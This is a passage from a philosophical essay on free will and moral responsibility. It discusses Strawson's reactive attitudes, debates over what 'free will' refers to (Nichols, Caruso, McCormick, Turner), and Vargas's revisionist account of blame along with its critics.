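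Strawson could answer that one reading in a laboratory doesn't show that people could live a lifetime without resentment. He already accepted that we can take the objective attitude for short periods. But skeptics don't need to take it toward everyone. They can keep love and ask people to give up only the attitudes that assume basic desert, perhaps replacing resentment with sadness or disappointment. Strawson's claim that we can't give up the reactive attitudes is very plausible for the whole range of them, but much less plausible for the part of resentment that is a desire to see the wrongdoer suffer.

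### Would it be rational to stop?

Strawson anticipates the complaint that he has described what people do, not what they should do. He answers that we can justify or criticize particular attitudes, but the practice as a whole "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification". He compares the practice to reasoning from past experience. We can criticize someone for generalizing from three cases, but we can't prove that reasoning from experience is reliable without relying on it, and we keep reasoning this way anyway.

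The comparison between resentment and reasoning from experience is weaker than it looks. People who gave up resentment could still think, make plans and care about others, but they could hardly plan anything without reasoning from experience. Blame also hurts other people, who can reasonably ask what justifies it. Heyndels accepts Hieronymi's account of what Strawson meant here, but doubts that it will convince incompatibilists that their question is meaningless.

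Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that when we criticize particular judgments within the practice of holding people responsible, we can't stop that criticism from extending to the whole practice. When we excuse people, we look beyond the act to what led to it. If we keep looking, we come to see the act as one more event in the world, and it becomes hard to find anyone to blame. The ordinary concern about whether the act was really the person's own leads us to this point without any special philosophical standard.

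Hieronymi's own account gives skeptics another argument. If people's demands adjust to what is usual, widespread bigotry could stop counting as disrespect. She answers that people can criticize their whole society by appealing to ideals such as equality, without having to prove these ideals first. But a skeptic could then appeal to the ideal that nobody should suffer for what was ultimately beyond his control. Hieronymi allows this kind of moral criticism, so Strawson can't dismiss it as a demand for external justification. Heyndels similarly suggests that incompatibilism comes from a wish within moral life to go beyond our existing standards.

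Strawson also argues that if we could choose whether to keep the reactive attitudes, it would be rational to decide by the gains and losses to human life, and the truth of determinism would be irrelevant. This argument is strong for friendship and gratitude, which would be worth keeping whether or not determinism is true, but weaker for punishment. If harming people who don't deserve it is itself a loss, we can't add up the gains and losses of punishment without knowing whether the people punished deserve it, and incompatibilists think this depends on determinism.

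By appealing to gains and losses, Strawson also moves closer to the optimist he criticized. McGeer (2014) reads him as partly a consequentialist, someone who justifies practices by their effects. Emilsson (2024), in *Minimal Optimism*, argues that creatures with our most general needs can't do without some concept of responsibility, and that this need justifies living by it whether or not determinism is true. Vargas also justifies the practice by what it does for people, though he thinks we should change the concept. Such arguments could show that we should keep holding people responsible, but not that people would deserve blame even if it did no good.

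### What the attitudes can support

De Mesel thinks that Strawson's early and late views fit together because they answer different questions. One is why we have the concept of responsibility. We have it because we care about how people regard one another, and the reactive attitudes express this concern. The other is whether a particular person is responsible, which depends on conditions such as knowledge and freedom from compulsion.

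The first of these answers is largely independent of metaphysics. Ruth cares whether Ines is loyal, and no discovery about neurons would make the betrayal an act of goodwill. Ruth doesn't need a theory of free will to ask for an explanation or to end the friendship. But compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about whether the conditions Strawson lists are enough for responsibility, and this disagreement matters most for basic desert.

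Strawson wanted his argument to cover desert. He says that when we feel indignation we partly withdraw our goodwill, and so become more willing to let an offender suffer, while an offender who feels guilty may accept punishment as "his due". This is a convincing description of how punishment can come to seem deserved. *P.F. Strawson on Punishment and the Hypothesis of Symbolic Retribution* reports that Watson was suspicious of how closely Strawson tied responsibility to retribution. Harris's case gives us reason to share that suspicion. The people who felt he ought to suffer often became less sure when they heard about his childhood, and we can't tell which feeling to trust just by observing that both are natural.

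## Does "free will" still name anything if ordinary beliefs about it are false?

Some compatibilists say that Martin was able to do otherwise as long as nobody compelled him and he had the means and opportunity to act differently. Many incompatibilists think that anyone who says this is no longer talking about free will. In 1788 Immanuel Kant called such accounts a "wretched subterfuge" that gave people only the freedom of a turnspit, a roasting device that turns by itself once wound up. In 1884 William James called the same approach "a quagmire of evasion".

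The surveys leave it unclear what ordinary people believe about free will. But suppose they believe their choices are undetermined in the way libertarians describe, and suppose this belief is false. We could conclude either that free will doesn't exist, or that it exists and people were wrong about what it is like.

### Atlantis and the sun

The neuroscientist Sam Harris repeated Kant's complaint in *Free Will* (2012), which Dennett criticized in a review. In his reply, Harris imagined a world where almost everyone believes in the lost kingdom of Atlantis. He compared compatibilists to people who say that Atlantis is real because it is the island of Sicily, which exists but isn't what the believers had in mind.

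Dennett preferred to compare free will with the sun. People once thought the sun went around the earth, and when astronomers corrected them, nobody concluded that there was no sun. In *Elbow Room* (1984) he had already argued that compatibilists keep the kinds of free will "worth wanting". People want to foresee the results of their actions, control their impulses, learn from mistakes and avoid being manipulated, and they can do all of this in a deterministic world. Dennett saw no reason to also want the power to act differently in exactly the same circumstances.

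An incompatibilist can give a reason to want that power. If people need it to deserve punishment, then anyone who wants punishments to be just should want people to have it.

### Banning the words

David Chalmers proposed a test for merely verbal disputes in 2011. Both sides stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree about anything.

If Sam Harris and Dennett discussed Martin's theft without the words "free will", they would agree that he thought about what he was doing, that he would have left if a neighbor had been watching, and that he had no libertarian power to escape the influence of his past. They would disagree about what most people believe, which is a question for surveys. They would also disagree about whether he deserves punishment. But they may mean different things by "deserves", so we should drop that word too and ask what ought to happen to Martin, and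 why. Dennett would punish him under a system of rules justified by its good effects. Sam Harris would also deter crime and restrain dangerous people, but he thinks it makes no sense to hate them. They still disagree about which attitudes and practices to keep, but much less than they seemed at first.

The compatibilist Michael S. Moore, however, thinks that guilty people ought to suffer even if it does no good. Pereboom denies this, and they would still disagree if they used the same vocabulary. The charge of changing the subject is therefore most serious against compatibilists who give "free will" a modest meaning and then use it to justify basic desert.

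### Two ways to give a word its reference

A word's reference is the thing it names. On the descriptive convention, a word names whatever fits well enough with the beliefs people associate with it. Chemists once believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Nothing fits that description, so there is no phlogiston. Similarly, if a witch is someone who has made a pact with the devil, there are no witches.

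On the causal-historical convention, which comes from the work of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, someone introduces a word by pointing to examples, and others learn it and pass it on. The word then names the kind those examples belong to, even if everyone is wrong about what that kind is like. Putnam imagined discovering that all cats had always been robots controlled from Mars. He thought we should say that cats are robots, not that there are no cats. *Free will eliminativism* (Caruso, 2015) gives the real example of whales, which people once took to be fish. Biologists reclassified whales as mammals and kept the word.

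Under this convention, a word is more likely to name something, but it can still fail to. McCormick (2022), in *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*, imagines that the chemist Johann Becher introduced "phlogiston" by pointing to some rust and then to smoke from a fire. If no single substance connected his examples, the word would have named nothing.

### How close does the fit have to be?

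On the descriptive convention, whether "free will" names anything depends on which beliefs about it matter most and how many of them have to be true. The table below lists five things people might expect free will to do, with two invented sets of weights that each add up to 100. We take reasons-responsiveness as the candidate for what the term names, and we assume that determinism is true.

| What people expect free will to do | Weight, version A | Weight, version B | Does reasons-responsiveness do it? |
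|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ordinary choices from seizures and compulsions | 30 | 15 | Yes |
| Let conscious thought affect what people do | 25 | 15 | Yes |
| Let people act differently with the same past and laws | 15 | 20 | No |
| Make people the ultimate source of their actions | 10 | 20 | No |
| Make wrongdoers deserve blame in the basic sense | 20 | 30 | Disputed |

In version A, reasons-responsiveness scores 75 if it is enough for basic desert and 55 if it isn't. In version B, it scores 60 if it is enough and 30 if it isn't. If a candidate needs 50 points to count as free will, reasons-responsiveness passes in version A either way, but in version B it passes only if it is enough for basic desert. If the threshold is 70, it passes only in version A, and only if it is enough for basic desert. If the threshold is 90, it fails in every case, and free will doesn't exist.

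Two people could therefore agree on every fact about Martin and still disagree about whether he has free will, because they chose different weights or pass marks. The last row is different because it depends on a moral question, whether responding to reasons is enough for basic desert. A compatibilist can't answer that question by setting a low pass mark, since a candidate that passes with 55 points still doesn't support basic desert.

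Turner (2013), in *(Metasemantically) Securing Free Will*, suggests choosing the weights by asking what people use the concept for. They developed it to deal with one another, and so to notice coercion, manipulation and failures to respond to reasons, not to track whether the microscopic state of the world had fixed everything else. Turner asks how society would benefit from treating two people differently if they were alike in mind and in every large-scale physical respect, but only one was deterministic at the microscopic level. On this approach, the first two rows would get most of the weight.

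Skeptics can reply that people also use the concept to justify prison sentences, and that this is among its most important uses. If so, the last row should count for a lot.

### Free actions and robot cats

Heller (1996), in *The mad scientist meets the robot cats*, applied Putnam's idea to free will. Compatibilists usually try to define free action, and their opponents answer with counterexamples such as people controlled by scientists. Heller pointed out that a counterexample may show only that the definition doesn't match our concept. If "free action" works like "cat", we should start with ordinary examples of free action and find out what they have in common. If determinism is true, those examples are determined, so some determined actions are free.

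Heller's argument shows at most that discovering determinism to be true would not show that nobody acts freely. It doesn't prove compatibilism, because if determinism is false, the original examples of free action might all be undetermined, and being undetermined might be essential to the kind.

In a 2001 reply to Heller, Russell Daw and Torin Alter doubted that "free action" names a natural kind, a group such as water or tigers whose members are alike whether or not anyone classifies them together. They also borrowed an example that van Inwagen had used against an older argument from ordinary examples. Suppose Martians put a device in every human brain at birth and use it to control everything anyone thinks or does. Martians would then have controlled the actions people pointed to when they learned the word "free", so on Heller's view some Martian-controlled actions would be free. But if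 we discovered the Martians, surely we should conclude that nobody had ever acted freely.

Turner answers by comparing "free will" to "solid". People tend to think solid things contain no empty space. On a common picture of modern physics, bricks are mostly empty space, but we still call them solid because forces between their particles make them behave much as we expected. But if every brick were a thin shell around a vacuum, and a demon instantly covered the hole whenever someone cut one open, we should say that bricks aren't solid after all. The word can still apply when some of our beliefs about solid things are false, but not when they are that far from the truth. Turner thinks Martian control would be like the hollow bricks, and determinism might be like the empty space between particles.

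An incompatibilist will object that determinism is no better than manipulation, as Pereboom argues with the case of Professor Plum. Turner replies that people had a practical need to detect manipulators but not determinism, so "free will" could apply to determined actions and not to manipulated ones. This explains well how the term might work, but it doesn't show that punishing Danny is fair and punishing Manny is unfair.

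Turner also considers what people would say if they learned more. People who called whales fish would have taken it back if they had learned some biology, which is a reason to think that "fish" never applied to whales. Similarly, if people would take back every claim that an action was free on learning that determinism is true, "free" might not apply to any action. Turner cites the early surveys by Nahmias and colleagues as evidence that most people wouldn't take these claims back. But many people misread the stories used in such surveys, so that evidence is weaker than it looked in 2013.

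In 2000, Susan Hurley gave a related reply to the argument that responsibility is impossible because nobody can choose all the grounds of their own choices. The essence of a kind is supposed to explain something about its members, as the structure of water explains why it boils and freezes as it does. An impossible property can't explain anything, so Hurley saw no good reason to treat an endless series of choices as the essence of responsibility, even if people think responsibility requires one.

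Her argument works best if responsibility is something we discover by studying examples, as we discover what water is. Galen Strawson could answer that responsibility is a moral standard, which can be impossible to meet. An impossible kind of fairness would explain nothing about the lotteries we have, but we wouldn't conclude from this that a perfectly fair lottery must exist.

### The beast that may or may not have existed

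Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue in *Ambiguous Reference* (2016) that people use both conventions. Hansen (2015), in *Experimental Philosophy of Language*, describes their four experiments, which concern an imaginary animal called the catoblepas. People had described it as having scales, a head like a bull's and a gaze that kills. In the story, researchers think these descriptions came from encounters with wildebeest.

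In the first experiment, participants tended to say that catoblepas don't exist, but they were less inclined to if they had first read that early scientists were wrong about many features of triceratops and, for example, mistook it for a bison. In the second, they agreed more strongly that "catoblepas" refers to wildebeest than that catoblepas exist. In the third, they tended to agree that catoblepas are wildebeest but not that wildebeest are catoblepas. The last experiment emphasized the word's causal history more, and participants still agreed that catoblepas are wildebeest but denied that catoblepas exist.

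Nichols and colleagues conclude that words for natural kinds are ambiguous. "Catoblepas are wildebeest" presupposes that there are such animals, so readers interpret "catoblepas" causal-historically, as referring to the animals that the use of the word traces back to. Without that presupposition, as in "Catoblepas exist", readers can take the word to refer to whatever fits the description, and conclude that nothing does.

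Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, hoped to show that the causal-historical theory was right after all. They rewrote the story so that medieval biologists had seen wildebeest and described them badly, then asked 80 people what textbooks should say about catoblepas. Of the 53 people who answered clearly, 30 treated catoblepas as real animals and 23 did not. In the next experiment, 89 percent of one group agreed that catoblepas "were real animals that were falsely described", and 82.5 percent of another group agreed that they "did not really exist". Devitt and Porter then showed both statements to 62 people, and half contradicted themselves, nearly always by agreeing with both.

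Ambiguity could explain these answers if people chose whichever meaning made each statement true. But when participants explained their answers, they showed no sign of noticing two meanings. Those who judged only one statement also gave average confidence ratings above 8 out of 10. Devitt and Porter now suspect that such experiments are poor tests of reference, because the words are new to the participants or the stories are fantastic. They also think that some natural kind words refer descriptively, some causal-historically, and some in both ways.

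The results aren't much clearer for a familiar animal. Hansen reports that in two experiments by Nick Braisby and colleagues, based on Putnam's robot cats, 58 and 76 percent of responses fitted the causal-historical prediction. We can't infer from any of these results how "free will" refers, because it isn't a word for an animal and most people have used it for years without having to say what would count as an example.

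### Can both sides be right?

In *Bound*, Nichols argues that the term "free will" has this ambiguity. He thinks we should interpret Galen Strawson's claim that free will doesn't exist descriptively, and Vargas's claim that free will isn't what we thought causal-historically. Strawson's claim is then true if nothing fits the description, and Vargas's can also be true. Nichols calls this a discretionary view because we can choose a convention to suit our practical interests.

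The view explains how the two sides talk past each other, but it may change little else. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that Nichols defends moral anger and retribution whichever convention we use, so denying free will changes only how he talks, not how he thinks we should live. The reviewer also notes that Nichols assumes without proving that the belief in undetermined choices is false, so he can't yet conclude that there is no free will, even on the descriptive convention.

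McCormick thinks a community sometimes has to choose one convention for everybody. Suppose a village healer named Anne is accused of witchcraft. Her friend says there are no witches, meaning that nobody has made a pact with the devil. A scholar interested in herbal medicine says there are witches and Anne is one, meaning that she has the same knowledge as the women people call witches. Both statements may be true, but the scholar's could get her killed. McCormick concludes that everyone in the village should use the friend's descriptive convention, because saving innocent people matters more than the scholar's research and he could easily call Anne a healer instead.

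### Naming an illusion

Caruso argues that Nichols should deny free will on both conventions. People couldn't have introduced the term "free will" by pointing to an example, as they could with "whale", so Caruso asks what they were trying to name. He thinks it was the experience of acting freely. If we responded to reasons but never felt free, he argues, we would probably never have developed the concept. People sometimes do purposeful things without this feeling, as when they spell out a message on a Ouija board and insist that they aren't moving the pointer. If all our actions felt like that, we could still tell voluntary movements from involuntary ones, but Caruso doubts that we would talk about free will.

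Caruso also points out that libertarians have long appealed to the feeling of freedom, and that reasons-responsiveness is too narrow and modern an idea to be what people originally had in mind. Practices of blame vary too much to be what they had in mind either. Tamler Sommers, for example, describes honor cultures in which people may take revenge on an offender's innocent relative. Caruso then assumes, as Nichols does, that we experience our choices as undetermined and that this experience is mistaken. If "free will" was meant to name something that we only seem to have, it names nothing.

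We could question that assumption. The *Introduction* to a journal issue on agency (Deery 2022) describes Terence Horgan's view that the experience of acting freely is compatible with determinism and that people misinterpret it. The few experiments on the question have had conflicting results.

McCormick's answer has two parts, neither of which depends on Horgan. She first objects that Caruso has added a description to the causal-historical convention. If people named whatever was going on when they felt free, "free will" refers to what those occasions had in common, which might be ordinary deliberation. The word fails to refer only if we add that the thing had to be undetermined. I think this is right, because an experience can help someone pick out a thing and still mislead him about what it is like. A man who points to a straight stick half under water and says "Let's call that stick Bendy"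 has named the stick, although it isn't bent.

Caruso could insist that people meant the undetermined power itself, not whatever lay behind the feeling. In the second part of her answer, McCormick grants for the sake of argument that the first attempt to name free will failed, but argues that people can try again and attach the term to something similar that does exist. She admits that this would change the subject, but sees nothing wrong with that if we do it openly and give reasons. She objects only when someone changes the subject while claiming to talk about the same thing.

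That is a good answer to Kant and Sam Harris, but compatibilists who use "free will" to name something new can't assume that it will do everything people expected of the old one.

### What should we say to the victim?

McCormick wants us to attach the term "free will" to something real because of what we owe to victims. In her example, a dictator named Vlad invades a neighboring country and orders attacks on hospitals and schools. Yulia loses her only child in an airstrike, and Vlad's soldiers assault her. She tells a tribunal that Vlad acted freely and is to blame. His lawyers reply that nobody has free will, and that he chose neither his genes nor his brutal upbringing.

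On Nichols's view, both sides could be speaking truly, but the tribunal has to reach a verdict. McCormick thinks it should clearly side with Yulia. A serious wrong implies that the victim doesn't matter, and failing to hold the wrongdoer responsible can seem to confirm that. Anne's case was different because the scholar lost almost nothing by giving up the word "witch". McCormick asks what eliminativists would tell Yulia if Vlad went unpunished. She accepts that they have a real concern about undeserved harm, but thinks that protecting and defending victims is more important.

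A skeptic could tell Yulia that Vlad knew what he was doing, that it was monstrous, that he must answer for it publicly, and that nobody will let him do it again. This affirms her worth without saying he deserves to suffer. It may still not be enough for her, and McCormick is right that skeptics should have to explain themselves to actual victims.

But McCormick's argument depends on what Yulia needs. If she needs recognition and safety, the tribunal may be able to provide both without basic desert. If she needs Vlad to suffer, calling what he did "free" doesn't make the suffering deserved. When McCormick says that we should side with Yulia even if the lawyers are right about basic desert, she is defending punishment on the grounds that victims need it, even though it may be undeserved. People can accept or reject that moral position whatever they take "free will" to mean.

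### Free actions as a natural kind

McCormick's second naming succeeds only if there is something suitable to name. In *Naturally Free Action*, Deery (2021) argues that free actions are a natural kind that we can make discoveries about. He relies on a theory that members of a kind tend to share a cluster of features because something keeps those features together. Tigers usually have stripes, four legs and a taste for meat, largely because of their common descent, but a tiger with three legs is still a tiger. Similarly, people usually choose freely when they use a cluster of related capacities, which might include imagining possible futures, comparing reasons and resisting impulses. Someone could lack one of these capacities, or have false beliefs about all of them, and still choose freely.

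Deery says in *Free Choices Are a Natural Kind* that this view overcomes the objection about Martian control. It could if the cluster includes being the source of one's own actions. On the theory he developed with Nahmias, the Martians would be the source of what we do, because they would adjust their signals to get the result they wanted. But that reply faces the same problems as the theory, such as what to say about a machine that controls people without wanting anything.

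Deery may well be right that such a cluster exists. Most skeptics already accept that people deliberate and control themselves, and that these capacities develop together as children grow. They deny that these capacities are enough for basic desert. Classifying the capacities as a natural kind gives them no reason to change their minds, because that classification doesn't settle what anyone deserves.

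Andrew Latham goes further than Deery. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, he argues that, given our concept of free will, our judgments about which actions are free can't be systematically false. But if no discovery could show that we lack free will, having it can't depend on anything we might discover to be missing, such as indeterminism or being the ultimate source of our actions. Incompatibilists think basic desert requires these things, so they could grant Latham's conclusion and still deny that anyone deserves to suffer.

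### What is left for practical interests to decide

Mallon, Machery and colleagues criticize philosophers who draw large conclusions from the assumption that one theory of reference is correct. Free will illustrates the problem. Whether we use "free will" to name reasons-responsiveness or reserve it for whatever control basic desert requires, we still have to ask whether reasons-responsiveness is enough for basic desert. A convention for using the term can't answer that question.

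Practical interests can help us decide how to talk about free will, but they don't always favor the same choice. If a doctor tells a patient recovering from addiction that he has no free will, the patient may conclude that trying is pointless, which is the bypassing mistake. But when a prosecutor says that Martin stole of his own free will, jurors may conclude that he ought to suffer for it. If the prosecutor means only that Martin understood what he was doing and could respond to reasons, it would be clearer to say that.

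## Should the concept of responsibility be revised rather than dropped?

Jurors who heard only that Martin understood what he was doing and could respond to reasons would still have to decide whether he deserves blame for stealing his grandmother's savings. In *Building Better Beings*, Vargas (2013) argues that people like Martin do deserve blame, although he thinks ordinary beliefs about free will are partly false. He calls this view revisionism because he wants us to revise our concept of responsibility and keep using it.

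### What people think and what they should think

Vargas separates the diagnostic question of what people now think responsibility is from the prescriptive question of what they should think it is. McCormick (2013), in *Anchoring a Revisionist Account of Moral Responsibility*, explains that most philosophers in this debate answer both questions together, by looking for the theory that best fits our considered judgments about cases and recommending it. This method counts against compatibilism if people's judgments turn out to be incompatibilist.

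Vargas can accept that result. He reads the surveys as showing that people have both compatibilist and incompatibilist intuitions, so no theory could satisfy all of them. But he sees little reason to think we can learn what responsibility really is from our intuitions. He can therefore give a partly incompatibilist answer to the diagnostic question and a compatibilist answer to the prescriptive one.

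In one of his examples, a man believes that acts are wrong only because God forbids them, and then loses his faith. The man could conclude that nothing is wrong, or that cruelty is wrong for some other reason and he had been mistaken about what makes acts wrong. He can't tell which conclusion to draw just from knowing that his old concept was religious.

People with an incompatibilist concept of responsibility face a similar choice. Vargas thinks we should give up our existing commitments only as a last resort, so he considers libertarianism first. He grants that several versions of it are consistent with known science. But he wants some evidence before accepting it, just as we would want evidence for extrasensory perception even if science didn't rule it out. Libertarianism requires indeterminism at the right points in people's decisions, and he finds nothing in brain science to suggest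 that it occurs there. That leaves revising the concept or dropping it, and we should revise it if a revised version can serve the same purposes as the old one.

### Correcting a belief and reassigning a word

Vargas calls a revision connotational when people give up a false belief about something and their word for it still names the same thing. People once believed that water was a basic element, and chemists corrected them without denying that water exists. A revision is denotational when the false belief helped to fix what the word named, so people have to assign the word to something similar. For example, traders who measure cloth by the length of the reigning king's foot might switch to a metal bar of about that length and still call it a foot. The word would name something new, but they could price cloth as before.

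The kind of revision that "responsibility" needs depends on how the word refers. Vargas thinks this matters little, as long as the replacement supports the same main inferences, guides the same practices and attitudes, and carries the same weight when people decide what to do.

McKenna objects that responsibility, unlike water, doesn't seem to have a hidden nature to discover. Pereboom asks whether the revised concept would be close enough to the old one to settle questions about blame and punishment. McCormick replies that Vargas starts from the concept's function, which is mainly to regulate judgments about who deserves praise and blame, so a successful revision will be close enough. If no replacement can serve that function, she thinks we should call the result elimination rather than revision.

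### Blame as moral education

Earlier theories, known as moral influence theories, tried to justify blame by its effects. Moritz Schlick in the 1930s and J. J. C. Smart in 1961 held, roughly, that blame is appropriate when it can influence what people do. But if people deserved blame only when it would improve them, a hardened criminal would deserve less blame than a first offender who is already sorry.

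Vargas tries to avoid this problem by justifying the practice of praising and blaming as a whole. He argues that over time it can "help mold us into creatures that respond to moral considerations". A girl whose friends are hurt when she lies may learn to notice what lying does to people, and later notice it without anyone telling her. Within the practice, though, we blame someone because she broke a moral norm she was able to follow, and a particular act of blame can be appropriate even if it improves nobody.

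To be responsible, a person must be able to recognize the relevant moral considerations and govern herself by them. Vargas thinks these abilities depend on circumstances as well as on the person, much as a swimmer's ability to reach the shore depends on the current. Roughly, a person has these abilities if she would recognize and act on the relevant considerations in a suitable share of situations like hers. To decide which share is suitable and which situations are similar, we should ask which standards a fully informed observer would choose to cultivate moral agency in creatures like us.

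Vargas's test is more demanding than Fischer and Ravizza's test of reactivity. Nora, who stole money to feed her addiction, passes their test even if a fire is the only thing that would have stopped her. But if she would take the money in nearly every situation like hers, Vargas can say that she isn't responsible for taking it.

Vargas argues that abilities vary with circumstances, citing experiments in which women did worse on a math test after hearing that it measured native ability. That evidence is now weaker, because in 2018 Paulette Flore and colleagues found no such effect among about 2,000 Dutch high-school students. But his general point doesn't depend on those experiments, since fear and exhaustion plainly affect what people notice.

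Vargas's account of desert follows from this two-level structure. People deserve blame when the norms of a justified practice call for it. This is not basic desert, because the norms have authority only if the practice does people good. It resembles what Rawls's judge means when he says that a defendant deserves two years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Vargas rejects the usual division between consequence-based and desert-based blame as too simple.

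Dennett also keeps the free will he thinks worth wanting, but he is less explicit about whether he is changing the ordinary concept. Vargas devoted a 2005 paper to that question (abstract on PhilArchive). P. F. Strawson thought the practice of holding people responsible neither needs nor permits an outside justification, but Vargas tries to provide one.

### A thief and a nurse

In Martin's case, the norm is that people shouldn't steal from someone who trusts them. He recognized this, since he knew the money wasn't his and thought of asking his brother. Martin had the ability Vargas requires if he would walk away in a suitable share of similar situations, in which he is alone at the machine and in debt but has someone he could call. Determinism doesn't count against this, because these situations differ slightly in their details and none repeats his exact past.

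Martin therefore deserves blame, even if he has already decided never to steal again and will learn nothing from his family's anger. How much he deserves depends on which norms would be best for the practice. If long prison sentences make thieves less sensitive to the harm they do, norms that require such sentences are hard to justify by their effects, and Martin doesn't deserve a long sentence.

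Suppose Tom, a junior nurse, is in the sixteenth hour of a shift that his manager ordered him to extend. A patient asks again whether anyone has phoned her daughter. Tom snaps that he is busy and walks away without noticing that she is frightened. He has broken a norm, and on an ordinary morning he would have noticed her fear at once. But if he would notice it in very few similar situations when this exhausted, he lacked the relevant ability, and Vargas can excuse him.

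A practice that excuses Tom may also have better effects than one that blames him. Blaming Tom can't help him notice what nobody so tired could notice, but blaming his manager might lead the manager to plan shifts differently. If Tom was exhausted because he had spent the previous night playing poker, however, and he could have foreseen what would happen, he might be responsible for making himself unfit to work.

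### Why keep responsibility at all?

McCormick sets three challenges for revisionists. The diagnostic challenge is to identify the ordinary concept of responsibility and show that some important part of it is implausible. The motivational challenge is to explain why we should revise the concept instead of eliminating it. The prescriptive challenge is to say exactly how we should revise it.

Tamler Sommers accepted that Vargas had shown revision to be possible, but pressed the motivational challenge by asking why responsibility is more like water, a concept we kept, than like witches, a concept we dropped. Vargas (2015), in *Desert, Responsibility, and Justification*, answers that the first half of his book was meant to show only that revision is possible, and that his positive theory is supposed to show why we should keep the concept. If our responsibility practices make us better and don't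 require libertarian freedom, we have a reason to keep them that we never had for hunting witches.

McCormick doubts that the positive theory can support this conclusion. People value being responsive to moral considerations, but that doesn't prove that it is valuable. Even if it is, we need not keep every practice that promotes it. She thinks the step from valued to valuable is especially hard for Vargas, because someone who distrusts intuitions about responsibility can't simply appeal to an intuition about value. But this problem matters little in an argument with Pereboom, who also wants wrongdoers to improve morally.

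The second step is harder. Pereboom thinks moral admonition and encouragement could educate people without blame that assumes desert. McCormick argues that if he is right, revisionists can't use the value of moral agency to show that we should keep blaming people, because they would need to prove that praise and blame are the only way to promote it.

I think McCormick asks too much of Vargas. A surgeon can justify an operation without proving that no other treatment would work, as long as the operation is better than the alternatives once we count the pain and the risks. Vargas likewise needs to show only that blame is better than the alternatives once we count its harms. McCormick doubts that it is, given how much anger blame involves. Her own later argument for keeping free will appeals to what we owe victims, so it doesn't require blame to improve anyone.

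### Is basic desert too central to remove?

Michael Robinson, a libertarian, argues that Vargas underestimates how much ordinary judgments of responsibility involve basic desert. He thinks that if basic desert is central to the concept of responsibility and nobody has it, we should eliminate responsibility. He adds that if people had only a modest kind of desert in mind, it would be hard to explain why so many of them see a conflict between responsibility and determinism, since that kind is so obviously compatible with determinism.

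Robinson also questions the comparison with water. We can be more certain that water exists than of what it is, because we can point to it. But it would be odd to say, "I'm not sure what miracles are, but I'm confident they occur." He thinks responsibility is more like miracles, because calling someone responsible is a moral classification, and we can't be confident that it applies to anyone before we know what it means.

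Vargas replies that ordinary judgments about desert commit people to very little. Someone who says that Ines deserves blame for betraying Ruth means that Ines did wrong and that the wrong calls for blame. The speaker need not have a view about why it does. Similarly, people can judge that a man is obliged to treat others well without having a theory of what makes obligations binding.

This reply is convincing for quarrels between friends but weaker for punishment. Most people in Bauer and Poama's survey leaned toward saying that criminals deserve to suffer even if it benefits nobody. They seem to have had a view about why punishment is deserved, or at least that it doesn't depend on anyone benefiting. If Vargas removes that view, he removes what skeptics want to remove. His theory may therefore revise most everyday blame but come close to eliminating retributive punishment.

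Kevin Timpe, who is otherwise sympathetic to the theory, suspects that if we take Vargas's reasons for revision seriously, it will be hard to justify many of the ways we now hold people responsible. He also points out that people can disagree about what the concept is for. A retributivist might say that it is mainly for identifying who ought to suffer, and no revised concept that avoids basic desert could do that.

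### Can the best practice blame the wrong people?

Victoria McGeer also wants to justify holding people responsible by its effects, but she finds a gap in Vargas's theory. He gives separate accounts of why the practice is justified and of who is a responsible agent, so the best practice might involve blaming people who aren't responsible. Suppose parents became more careful if everyone blamed any parent who left a child in a hot car. Blaming all such parents, even the few who could not have remembered, might save the most lives. It would then be right, by the practice's standards, to blame people who lacked the ability that responsibility requires.

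Vargas hopes to keep the gap small by choosing standards of ability that fit the practice closely. He adds that responsibility is only one moral concern among many, so a wider moral theory could still condemn a practice that is unfair to those parents. This division is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the skeptics' main complaint, which is that blame is unfair to people who lack ultimate control. Vargas can't reject that complaint just by showing that blame has good effects.

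McGeer closes the gap by connecting ability more closely to blame. She thinks a person's capacity to respond to moral reasons grows and shrinks over time, depending partly on how others treat them. A teenager who forwards a humiliating photo of a classmate may see nothing wrong with it until her friends get angry. On McGeer's view, their anger appeals to her capacity to respond to moral reasons and can also help give her that capacity. Jules Holroyd, who compares the two positions, calls Vargas's view circumstantialism and McGeer's scaffolded responsiveness.

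Vargas says he could adopt this more flexible idea of capacity. But he objects that McGeer would have to treat blame as a mistake in some cases where it seems appropriate. Robert Harris, who mocked his brother for feeling sick after the murders, might be such a case if no criticism could have influenced him. McGeer would then face the same difficulty with hardened criminals that Schlick and Smart did. Vargas can still blame Harris, as long as Harris was able to recognize and act on the reasons against killing.

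### Blaming people for what they did

Ruth is angry with Ines because Ines betrayed her. If Ruth said, "I'm angry because anger like mine helps sustain a useful practice," Ines could fairly reply that Ruth had stopped talking about the betrayal. Theories that justify blame by its effects therefore seem to give the wrong reason for it.

Vargas's two levels provide an answer, and he relies on them in his latest full statement, in the 2024 edition of *Four Views on Free Will* (reviewed by Blomberg under the same title). He argues there that the practice needs a forward-looking justification, while anger, guilt and punishment within it have a backward-looking one, for example that someone intentionally broke a moral norm. Pereboom, who debates him in the book along with Fischer and Kane, prefers to justify each instance directly by its future effects. Vargas's 2025 works listed on PhilPeople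 are on Latin American and Latinx philosophy and don't change his position.

Matthieu Queloz argues that separating the levels isn't enough, because people can think about both at once. Blame works only if people treat the moral reasons for it as having authority of their own. Someone who comes to believe that these reasons matter only because of their effects may feel alienated from them, and blame may then stop working. Queloz suggests using the effects of blame to explain why we have the practice, but not to justify it.

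The danger is real but easy to exaggerate. Most people know that promising is a useful institution, yet they still keep a promise because they made it. Similarly, Ruth can know why societies need blame and still care about the betrayal.

The problem is more serious when the punishment is severe. A prisoner can accept that he broke the law and still ask why he should lose ten years of his life so that other people develop better moral habits. A Kantian would object that this treats him merely as a means. Vargas can't reply, as a retributivist can, that the prisoner deserves the sentence in the basic sense. He can point out that the prisoner has also benefited from living among people whom the practice made more considerate. That answer may be enough for a reprimand or a fine, but it seems too weak for ten years in prison, especially if the prisoner benefited very little.

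### Does blame make people better?

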